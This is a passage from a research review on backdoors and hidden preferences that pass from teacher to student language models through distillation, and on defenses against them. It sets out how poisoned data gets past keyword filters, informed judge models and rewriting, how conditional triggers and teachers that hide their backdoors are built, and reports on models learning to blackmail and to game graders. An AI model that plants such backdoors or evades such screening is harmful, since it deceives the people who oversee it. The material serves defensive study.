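The teacher was given a hidden instruction to favor a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and a request to be brief, then answered the 52,000 Alpaca instructions. The researchers removed replies that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target. They then used GPT-5.1-mini, which was given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked, to check each remaining reply three times for any favorable sentiment, and removed every reply it flagged at least once. The remaining replies were mostly short, ordinary answers, such as unit conversions and definitions.

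The researchers asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favorite religion, leader or country. Students of a teacher without the hidden instruction almost never named the target. The table shows how often students of the poisoned teacher named it after each of three treatments of the filtered data. The first treatment removed 10% of replies at random and serves as a baseline. In the second, a judge model that knew the details of the attack searched the data again. In the third, GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every reply.

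| Student | Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

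Each question is worth 2 points, so small differences mean little. Draganov and colleagues say that even the strongest defenses reduced the effect only marginally. That description is more accurate for the judge than for rewriting, which cut GPT-4.1 Mini's preference for Reagan by more than two thirds. But no treatment reliably returned the students to the level of the clean controls.

The attack also worked despite filters for unusual word frequencies and four methods for flagging unusual patterns in numerical representations of the text. In the test most favorable to the defense, the researchers trained a classifier on examples of the poisoned data itself. It identified which of five sources a reply came from about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Filtering with this classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini, but the other three preferences remained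 at 34% to 56%.

The same teacher influenced students from several other families. After training on 20,000 replies, Llama 3.1 8B named Reagan 74% of the time and Catholicism 40% of the time. The rates were 96% and 12% for Qwen3 14B, and 6% and 38% for Gemma 4 12B. Clean controls scored zero. Gemma 4 is the student closest to the teacher's family, so its low rate for Reagan is further evidence that the attack does not need a shared starting model. (Results also varied with the student's size and the share of poisoned data, which the next section takes up.)

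The researchers then made the preference conditional. They had Gemma rewrite the instructions with a hidden preference for Reagan and answer them with a hidden preference for Catholicism, then filtered out open references to both. Half of the 50,000 training examples came from this set and half were clean. All four main students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B) named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned an unrelated subject. Mentioning the United States also raised the rate, but by less, so the trigger was not fully selective. Swapping the roles of Reagan and Catholicism worked much less well. The conditional preference persisted despite both the informed judge and rewriting. It was also harder to find by questioning the finished model, whereas direct questions always raised suspicion about models with the unconditional preference.

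The filtered text was probably still related to the targets. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up studies traced the transfer to subtle cues in meaning that people and judge models can often identify. For instance, text that favors Britain might mention rain or use British turns of phrase without naming the country. Such cues would explain why the attack works across model families, since models from different developers learn many of the same associations. They would also explain why rewriting helps only partly, since a paraphrase keeps much of the meaning.

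Yet text with more obvious praise did not work better. Draganov and colleagues used a steering vector to make a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model openly favor each target, then trained students of 12 and 13 billion parameters on 10,000 of its unfiltered replies. The success rate stayed below 20% in most settings. They call this result confusing, and it suggests that a small teacher's influence depends on how experimenters give it the trait.

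*Phantom Transfer* shows that text from a weaker model can change a stronger one even after heavy filtering, but it does not show that unsafe compliance would transfer the same way. A favorite country is a matter of taste, so the student has no correct answer or safety training to counteract the change. The main datasets also contained only poisoned replies, and even in the conditional version, half the replies were poisoned.

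### Blackmail from a smaller teacher

In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) tested whether training on another model's replies can pass on blackmail, a behavior that safety training should resist. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, almost always chooses blackmail in a scenario where a model finds compromising emails and has a goal that conflicts with the company's. Conmy used LoRA to train Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter chat model, on Gemma's replies to 20,000 general prompts. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from 4.7% to 25.8%, with rates between 21% and 31% in three training runs.

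The student, Nemotron, is almost four times the teacher's size but uses only about 12 billion of its parameters for each token, which complicates the size comparison. Conmy compared the student with the same model before distillation, not with a student of a harmless teacher. Since distillation alone can weaken safety training, some of the increase may not come from Gemma's tendency to blackmail. Training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the same replies produced almost no blackmail.

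About 4% of the prompts involved role-play, which seemed the most likely source of the behavior. Deleting them left the blackmail rate unchanged at 26.2%. When Conmy kept these prompts but replaced Gemma's answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails, the rate fell to 8.7%. The harmful influence therefore did not come only from the role-play answers, but a few hundred good role-play examples could counteract much of it.

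## Whether larger students resist or absorb the poison

Testing how a student's size matters requires giving the same poison to students of several sizes, so a single pair of models, such as Conmy's Gemma teacher and Nemotron student, isn't enough. A larger student may use its knowledge to resist a false label, as Burns and colleagues' larger students often did with ordinary mistakes, or it may absorb the poison more easily by learning a rare pattern from fewer examples.

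### Distillation into students of different sizes

Mansurov and colleagues distilled each of their backdoored teachers into two students. The table shows how often the students refused requests containing the trigger after logit distillation on everyday questions.

| Trigger | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Gemma 4B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 16.5% | 11.0% | 41.5% | 17.0% |
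| One number | 10.5% | 6.5% | 44.0% | 27.0% |
| Another number | 17.0% | 7.0% | 46.0% | 22.5% |
| Three common words | 69.0% | 19.0% | 85.5% | 56.5% |

The larger student refused more often in all eight comparisons. Its conditional gap was also larger each time, averaging 37.6 points compared with 17.1 for the smaller student.

This result fits the second expectation, but the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of resembling the teacher. The larger student in each pair is also the same size as its teacher and starts from the same weights, which favors subliminal learning. When the training data consisted only of lists of numbers, the same-size students again had larger gaps on average (11.2 points against 4.7).

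A small comparison by Sumit and colleagues has the same problem. They used LoRA to train 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama students from one 3-billion-parameter teacher with a randomly placed trigger. The larger student refused triggered requests 14 points more often than unaltered ones, and the smaller student 6 points. But selectivity was slightly below zero in both (−0.036 and −0.011), so the larger student had only become more likely to refuse requests with any odd string. The training method mattered more than size. With full fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter student refused triggered requests 36 points more often than unaltered ones, with a selectivity of 0.16. Each figure comes from one run.

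Draganov and colleagues avoided the problem of shared weights by using GPT-4.1 Mini to teach Gemma 3 students of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They made 30 datasets of 10,000 replies, instructing the teacher to favor a different public figure for each dataset, and trained all three students on the same data with the same settings. The 27-billion-parameter student picked up the teacher's preference for more of the figures than either smaller student did.

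That result also favors faster learning, but with reservations. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1 Mini's size, so the teacher may be stronger than all three students. The same training settings may suit one size better than another. Size made no clear difference in the previous section's experiments with four targets. Before any strong defense, GPT-4.1 named the target in 57% of its answers on average and GPT-4.1 Mini in 60%.

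### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The best-known result on size comes from models trained without a teacher. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

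The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The larger models were also trained on more clean text, so the constant number of poisoned documents could result from two effects cancelling out. Larger models might learn the backdoor faster while the extra clean text dilutes it. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. This made little difference, so dilution was weak and left little for a size effect to offset.

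The result supports neither expectation, but it is a poor test of resistance. A model trained from random weights has learned little that could counteract a poisoned document, whereas a student in distillation has already finished pretraining. There was also no later safety training to counter the gibberish.

Souly and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the student's situation, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the result, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They didn't compare Llama models of different sizes in this experiment.

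In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) compared Llama chat models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Their poisoned examples paired harmful requests containing a trigger with a single word of agreement and no harmful answer. At both sizes, the backdoor took hold at around 50 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000. GPT-3.5 also learned to agree when it saw the trigger, but it usually stopped there, while the Llama models often continued with a harmful answer. A student's safety training might therefore block the harmful content without stopping the student from learning the trigger.

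### When the share matters instead

*SilentCall* (2026) separates the effects of the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data, using 161 training runs on one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The planted behavior is a hidden call to an outside tool. The model never acquired the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. The backdoor became common at about 1,000 examples and above. The required number evidently varies widely between behaviors and training methods, so neither Tan and colleagues' 50 nor Souly and colleagues' 250 is a general threshold.

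Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their hidden preferences. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean replies worked as well as one twice the size with the same 40% share of poisoned replies.

The likely reason for the difference is that this experiment had no trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one weight in a model responds only to the trigger. It starts at 0 and moves 1% of the remaining distance toward 1 on each triggered example. After n such examples it equals

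1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 0.63 for 100 examples and 0.92 for 250. Clean examples don't activate this weight, so adding a million of them changes nothing. A weight for a general preference, by contrast, is active on every example. Poisoned replies pull it toward 1 and clean replies pull it toward 0, so it settles near the poisoned share, which is 0.4 in both of Draganov and colleagues' datasets.

In real training, weight decay shrinks the trigger's weight even during clean steps, which is why the share appears in the ridge-regression formula from the theory section. Clean steps can also change other weights that the trigger uses. When Souly and colleagues continued training a backdoored model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. Still, the screening company should not expect to dilute a few hundred false approvals by collecting more ordinary requests.

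### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. A student that began as a copy of the original model and trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A second student, trained on both sets, answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the name and never when it didn't.

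The extra training steps don't explain this, because training for as many steps on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. Training favors the task because it is the more prominent feature, and ordinary conversations don't activate it. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The model predicts that, in a conversation containing the name, the student shows this fraction of the teacher's trait:

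L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76. With only 500 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise L above 0.25.

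The experiments fit the formula in several ways. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero, and the student needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. But the formula does not account for more clean data weakening the backdoor again once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

The effect was smaller for unsafe behavior. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the grading of simple tasks, always after an instruction to do so. A student trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When clean examples made up 80% of the training data, the rate rose to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed near 4%.

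The accuracy that makes the screening company trust its weak supervisor could also make the backdoor more precise. This small model labels thousands of requests that lack the rare word but have the same format as the triggered ones, and most of these labels are correct. These clean examples show the student that dangerous requests are normally unsafe, so it has reason to connect the false approvals with the word. A less accurate supervisor would probably make this contrast less clear.

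Clarke and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits suggests this would matter most for types of input that never carried the trigger in training. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all 7. A small network trained on these images and on unpatched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 classified almost any patched 0 to 4 as a 7, with or without additional clean data. But it misclassified only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. That rate rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 to the training data.

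The company's student might likewise approve the kinds of triggered requests it saw in training, regardless of the other labels. The correct labels would mainly help it apply the rule to new kinds of dangerous requests. Clarke and colleagues did not test this with a weak supervisor, and their language-model students were no larger than their teachers.

### Newer comparisons of size

Early studies of poisoned fine-tuning data mostly found that larger models were more vulnerable. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in a 770-million-parameter model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models learn harmful behavior faster on average, although larger Gemma 2 models were probably less susceptible than smaller ones.

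*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports a similar difference between Qwen 2.5 models. Five poisoned examples had no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but gave an average backdoor success rate of 25.6% in the 7-billion-parameter model, with individual runs ranging from 3.3% to 58.3%. With 15 examples, the success rate in the larger model reached 96.1%.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) found that attack success rose with model size in every configuration, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with no sign of leveling off. The planted behavior was a fixed string, so the result may not hold for more complex actions.

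*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives the best evidence for resistance. The poison had no trigger and consisted of public discussion posts favoring one of two options. Models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters absorbed about the same bias in pretraining. After the same instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Larger models may therefore absorb a bias as readily as small ones but lose more of it in later clean training.

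Other comparisons show no steady trend with model size. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that disabled refusals worked 72% to 82% of the time in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters but poorly in those with up to 4 billion. Smaller and larger models were both highly vulnerable to backdoors that caused wrong classifications, but these worked only 2% to 15% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked at 8 and 12 billion parameters and failed at 7 and 70 billion. The models come from different families, which may matter more than their size.

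Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, likewise found no steady trend between 1 and 4 billion parameters. When the trigger was a topic, attacks succeeded 64% to 72% of the time in all three of their base models. The pattern was more complicated when they trained software agents to issue a harmful command in response to a trigger. The table shows how often the models issued the command without and with the trigger, after training on 156 clean examples and either 31 or 156 poisoned ones.

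| Model | 31 poisoned examples | 156 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0% → 90% | 5% → 100% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 15% → 20% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama chat, 3 billion | 35% → 70% | 85% → 100% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 0% → 0% | 70% → 100% |
| Qwen chat, 4 billion | 0% → 15% | 100% → 100% |

With little poison, the larger models were harder to backdoor. With more poison, they issued the harmful command on most inputs, even without the trigger. Only the smallest model had a well-hidden backdoor at both poison levels. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a test of only about 20 inputs. The 4-billion-parameter models also belong to a different family from the others.

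Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found a possible parallel with random poison that has no trigger. They measured how much a poisoned share ε worsens a model's predictions of clean text, and the damage roughly followed

C · ε^a.

Both C and a were higher in larger models. A higher C increases the damage at every poisoned share ε, but a higher a makes the damage shrink faster as ε falls. Heavy poisoning could therefore harm larger models more than smaller ones, while light poisoning could harm them less. These results concern general performance, so they provide little evidence about whether a model learns a backdoor.

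### What a clean test of size would hold fixed

The expectation that larger students learn the poison faster has more support overall. It fits the comparison of two Qwen 2.5 models, the October 2026 pretraining study and, despite their confounds, most of the distillation results. The evidence that larger students resist the poison comes mainly from ordinary weak labels and from bias that fades after instruction tuning. Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant across model sizes supports neither view, and neither do the irregular results across model families. None of these experiments holds a backdoored teacher fixed while varying the size of students larger than it.

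A clean test would use one small teacher and several larger students, none of which starts from the teacher's weights. The students should come from one family and have the same pretraining data. Many current families don't meet this condition because developers use distillation to improve the smaller models, as Mansurov and colleagues note of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The Pythia models come closer to meeting it, but they would all need the same safety training first.

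Every student would then train on the same prompts and teacher outputs, with the same number and share of triggered examples. The fine-tuning method should also stay the same, given how much LoRA changed Sumit and colleagues' result. A single learning rate might favor one size, so the researchers would have to tune the rate for each student on clean data. Each size would also need several training runs, along with the clean-teacher and control-string comparisons described earlier.

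To distinguish between the two expectations, the researchers could plant two behaviors with equal exposure to the trigger: one that contradicts what the students know, such as labeling an obviously dangerous request safe, and one that is arbitrary, such as preferring one of two equally good answers. If larger students learned the arbitrary behavior faster but the false approvals more slowly, both expectations would be right. Measuring each student's answers to the dangerous requests before training would show whether it had any knowledge that could help it resist.

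## Tests of defenses

It is unclear whether larger students resist backdoors better, so the screening company can't rely on size for protection. Filtering the teacher's text largely failed in Draganov and colleagues' experiments. The company could instead inspect the teacher, change the training signal, repair the finished student or test the student for hidden behavior. Only one of the defenses below was tested against a planted backdoor in a student larger than its teacher, and in that test the attacker had tampered with the student.

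### Checking the teacher

Testing a small teacher model before training on its labels would not catch every backdoor. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (NeurIPS 2025) describes image classifiers with distillation-conditional backdoors, in which the trigger does nothing to the teacher but works on a student distilled from it, even if the user distills on clean images.

To build a teacher that passes on a backdoor without showing it, the attacker simulates the user's distillation. The attacker distills the current teacher into a stand-in student and measures how that student responds to the trigger. The attacker then adjusts the teacher so that its next student will respond more strongly, while the teacher still classifies triggered images correctly. Someone who tested only the teacher's answers would therefore find nothing wrong, even if they knew the trigger. The attack worked across several datasets,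 model designs and distillation methods, and the teachers resisted existing backdoor detectors.

Wang and Zhao suspect a simpler mechanism, in which the trigger may be one of the patterns that fool most image classifiers, and the attacker has only trained the teacher to ignore it. The student can't learn to ignore the pattern from clean images because they never contain it. To test this, Wang and Zhao built a version of the attack without the stand-in student. It finds a pattern that fools both a clean teacher and that teacher's student, then trains a new teacher to ignore the pattern. If they are right, students of clean teachers would be vulnerable too, and a user could check this by testing one with the same trigger.

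A student can acquire a backdoor even when its teacher is clean. In Ma's attack on image classifiers, the attacker alters images until an untampered teacher misclassifies them as a chosen category, and also adds a trigger to them. The student trains on the teacher's errors and learns to link the trigger with that category. The attack worked when the attacker poisoned 10% of the images. An attacker might target the screening company in the same way, by writing dangerous requests that an untampered small model misclassifies as safe and putting the rare word in each.

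### Removing suspicious differences in probability

Fu and colleagues showed that in on-policy distillation, a backdoor passes to the student through the difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger. Their defense, Difference Gated Distillation, is designed to remove this difference without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

For each prompt, the defender finds words that are uncommon in general text and has a language model replace them with synonyms. The student answers the original prompt. At each token of the answer, the teacher computes its probabilities twice, once for the original prompt (q) and once for the reworded one (r). The defender measures how far apart they are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

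s = ½ · D(q‖m) + ½ · D(r‖m), where m = (q + r) / 2.

If s is above a threshold τ, the student trains on r instead of q. Fu and colleagues recommend a strict threshold of 0.0025. If only two words are possible, changing the probability of one from 50% to 58% is enough to exceed it.

In the test of the defense, the teacher and student were both Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters, and 2% of the prompts contained the trigger. The table compares the defense with four older ones.

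| Defense | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Difference Gated Distillation | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 points |
| Deleting out-of-place words (ONION) | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.2 points |
| Mixing in a clean model's weights | 40.8% | 23.3% | 17.5 points |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 50.8% | 25.0% | 25.8 points |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 55.0% | 31.7% | 23.3 points |

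ONION reduced the conditional gap just as much, but its student still gave harmful answers to a fifth of requests without the trigger. Difference Gated Distillation is the only defense in the table that lowered both rates.

It also made the student less capable. The next table shows how the threshold affects attack success and scores on ordinary tests of instruction following, broad knowledge (MMLU) and grade-school math.

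| Threshold | Attack success rate | Instructions | MMLU | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 55.7% | 53.2% | 24.3% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% | 35.2% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 73.1% | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 75.0% | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% | 35.4% |

With the recommended threshold, the student scores about 7 points lower on instructions and 4 points lower on MMLU than with the loosest one. Fu and colleagues give no scores for an undefended student, so the total drop may be larger. The math scores vary too much between runs to show a trend.

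This test did include a deliberate attacker, but the attacker used an uncommon word, which is the kind the defense replaces. De Muri and colleagues' triggers consist of common words, so the defender would leave them in place. Even replacing them might not help much. In the invented French example from the section on clean data, one trigger word raises the probability of a French answer from 0.01% to 0.3%. The divergence is about 0.0009, well below the recommended threshold, so the student would still train on the shift.

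The screening company could adapt the idea to labels. It would replace the uncommon words in each request, have the small model label the request again, and have a person check the requests whose labels changed. If the attacker's rare word causes the false approvals, the wrongly approved requests should be among those the person checks. Fu and colleagues did not test this version.

### Choosing which weak labels to trust

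Other methods try to reduce a weak supervisor's ordinary errors. These errors can be severe when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data, as Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found with image classifiers in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). Their supervisor was AlexNet, an early network with about 60 million parameters, and their student was a much more capable network with about 86 million. On undamaged photographs, the supervisor's accuracy was 54.9% and the student's was 66.8%. When the supervisor labeled photographs with 19 kinds of damage it had not trained on, such as blur, the student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of them.

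RAVEN, a proposed remedy, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. The student trains first on examples where all the supervisors agree, then on all the examples, with a weighted average of the supervisors' answers as the label. Training alternates between updating the student and updating the supervisors' weights, so supervisors whose answers fit the student's predictions receive more weight. The procedure usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it used no ground-truth labels.

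On three sets of images from unfamiliar places or times, a single supervisor averaged 45.6% accuracy and its student averaged 46.8%. A student of three equally weighted supervisors averaged 49.7%, and a student trained with RAVEN averaged 51.5%. The test most related to safety used Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion parameters for each supervisor and 7 billion for the student. The supervisors had learned to judge which chatbot replies were more helpful, but had to judge which were less harmful. GPT-4o preferred the student's replies to reference replies 61.4% of the time with one supervisor, 64.0% with RAVEN and 67.0% when the student trained on correct labels.

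Jeon and colleagues did not test RAVEN against an attacker. Their supervisors mostly differed only in their random seeds. Supervisors built from the same tampered download would probably agree on the false approvals, as the theory section explains. RAVEN would then treat those approvals as reliable and include them among the examples it uses first.

RAVEN could also fail if only one of three supervisors has the backdoor, because it gives each supervisor a single weight for all examples. If the tampered supervisor is the most accurate on ordinary requests and gets a weight of 0.6, the average label on a triggered request is only 40% unsafe, which pushes the student toward approval. With equal weights, the average label would be 67% unsafe, and the student would learn to flag the request. An attacker would therefore have a reason to make the tampered model as accurate as possible on ordinary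 requests.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a single supervisor and discards its least reliable labels. A trust function is a small network that reads the supervisor's internal activations after the supervisor has answered a question and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers train it on questions with known answers, then apply it to new questions without them. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

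When a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supervised a 14-billion-parameter one on general knowledge questions, the student scored 86.0% with randomly chosen labels, 87.1% with labels selected by a trust function and 87.0% with correct labels. The gain was larger on chess puzzles, where the student scored 38.1% with random labels, 44.1% with trusted labels and 39.9% with correct labels. Some of the trusted moves marked wrong in the puzzle database were better than the official answers. The trust function also tended to select easier puzzles, and its selections gave the student a more consistent training signal.

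A trust function needs correct labels for training, and it became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also was not tested against a deliberate attacker. If the labeled questions don't contain the trigger, the trust function has no examples of the planted error to learn from. A backdoored supervisor's activations on a triggered request might look much like its activations on a safe one, in which case the trust function would give the false approval a high score.

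A low overall error rate would not rule this out. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a way to set the cutoff with a small labeled sample. If n sampled labels pass the cutoff and a share r of them are wrong, the true error rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

The test used a cutoff that kept this bound below 10%, and 16.1% of the labels passed. The screening company could meet the same target even if 2% of the labels it kept were false approvals of triggered requests.

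### Repairing the student with a clean small teacher

W2SDefense, the method in Zhao's paper on unlearning, uses a clean small model to remove a backdoor from a large one, the reverse of the weak-to-strong attack. It is designed for a defender who has downloaded a poisoned large model and wants to adapt it to a task with LoRA. The defender needs access to the large model's weights, clean training data with correct labels, and a small model from a trustworthy source.

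The defender first fully fine-tunes the small model, usually BERT, on the clean data, then trains the large student on the same data with LoRA. The loss has the same three parts as in the attack (labels, outputs and hidden states), but it compares the outputs by Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared difference.

The students were Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 models, and the tasks were the same as in the attack: film reviews (SST-2), customer reviews (CR) and news stories (AG News). The table shows the average attack success rate across the three students, first after ordinary LoRA training on clean data and then after W2SDefense.

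| Trigger | SST-2 | CR | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 97.5% → 5.2% | 95.4% → 5.8% | 93.4% → 7.7% |
| Inserted sentence | 91.1% → 10.2% | 94.0% → 11.2% | 93.9% → 16.6% |
| Grammatical structure | 19.8% → 15.7% | 20.3% → 13.5% | 89.2% → 33.6% |

With rare characters as the trigger, the attack success rate after the defense is close to what ordinary misclassification could produce, so the backdoor may be gone. The grammatical trigger barely worked on either set of reviews even before the defense, so those two results can't be used to judge the defense. On AG News, the grammatical trigger worked well before the defense, and a third of the attacks still succeeded afterward. Accuracy on clean examples never fell by more than 3 points.

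Pruning, an older defense, was much less consistent. Against the rare-character trigger, it matched W2SDefense for Llama 3 on AG News, with an attack success rate of 7.1%, but left the rate at 99.3% for Qwen2.5 on SST-2.

W2SDefense also worked when GPT-2 was the teacher, and when the attacker had poisoned the large model on the same dataset that the defender used. In a summarization test with Qwen2.5, it reduced the attack success rate from 95.6% to 0.2%.

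The defense was no less effective on larger students. For Qwen2.5 models on SST-2, it reduced attack success from 98.7% to 4.5% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 94.4% to 6.4% at 3 billion and from 100% to 3.4% at 14 billion. Even the smallest of these models is more than four times the size of the larger standard BERT. The paper also lists a 7-billion-parameter model, but its four figures are identical to those for Llama 3 in the main results, so they may not come from Qwen2.5.

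Zhao also tested the terms of the loss separately, using the inserted-sentence trigger on SST-2. These are the attack success rates.

| Terms in the loss | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and outputs | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and hidden states | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Matching the teacher's hidden states accounts for most of this defense's effect, whereas in the attack it had almost no effect without also matching the outputs. A likely reason is that the clean training data never contain the trigger. A poisoned model answers clean reviews much as a clean model does, so matching the teacher's answers corrects very little. Matching the hidden states changes how the student represents every review, which may overwrite the features that the backdoor depends on.

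If that is right, the repair may depend more on how much the student has to change than on whether the teacher is clean. Zhao could have checked this by using a small teacher with an unrelated backdoor. The paper's theoretical argument doesn't settle the question, because it explains how a small teacher removes a backdoor with the same information-bottleneck inequality that the attack paper uses to explain how one strengthens it.

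The tests covered standard backdoors, but not ones designed to survive this repair. They also didn't include a chat model that complies with harmful requests. W2SDefense suits a company that distrusts its large model and trusts a small one, while the screening company has the opposite problem.

### Realignment and later safety training

An aligned teacher can also correct unsafe behavior that has no trigger. Askin and colleagues made student models broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on one narrow task, then distilled an aligned teacher into them. Teacher and student were the same size, between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Text, logit and on-policy distillation on varied everyday prompts all brought misaligned answers close to the original model's level. Misalignment had transferred only partly from misaligned teachers to aligned students, and the researchers suggest that the students'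 extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference.

The choice of training text mattered little for whether the repair worked. An aligned teacher's probabilities restored the student's alignment even when the text was the misaligned data that had caused the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers also worked with almost any task, regardless of which task had caused the misalignment. But these students misbehaved on ordinary prompts, so the teacher's signal could correct the behavior directly. A backdoored student misbehaves only when the trigger is present, so training on prompts without it would not correct the behavior directly.

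Souly and colleagues tested whether later training removes a backdoor, using models that answered in German when they saw a trigger. As a stand-in for safety training, they taught the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, though not to zero. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. In the backdoored Llama 3.1 chat model from the previous section, 100,000 clean examples nearly eliminated the backdoor.

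These results are encouraging, but Souly and colleagues say they have not tested realistic safety training. The training on German questions also targeted the planted behavior itself. A company could train against harmful answers, which it already knows it doesn't want, but not against a planted preference it has never thought of. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models.

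Too little clean training may make a backdoor harder to find. Right after poisoning, the Pythia model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly stopped these mistakes, but the model's response to the real trigger faded slowly. If a company stopped training after the mistakes ended but before that response faded, the model would still have a weaker but more selective backdoor.

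### Auditing the student

The company has to test the finished model to check whether a repair worked or whether a new student needs one. It can follow the design of Sumit and colleagues' experiments, which give the teacher and student the same requests, use control strings, put the trigger in more than one position and include a no-teacher control.

If the teacher and student receive the same requests, the auditor can see which responses changed during distillation. If they receive different requests, part of the difference between the models could come from the requests, because some are more likely than others to draw a refusal.

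The control strings show whether the student learned the trigger or only responds more cautiously to unusual text. Testing the trigger in several positions helps avoid missing a backdoor like the one in Gemma's student, which worked mainly at the end of a request.

The no-teacher control helps the company decide what to fix. If the poisoned examples alone can teach the backdoor, as they did for the Llama students, replacing the teacher but keeping those examples would achieve little. A fuller audit would add a student trained by a clean teacher and include near misses, such as the trigger in capital letters, which Sumit and colleagues did not test.

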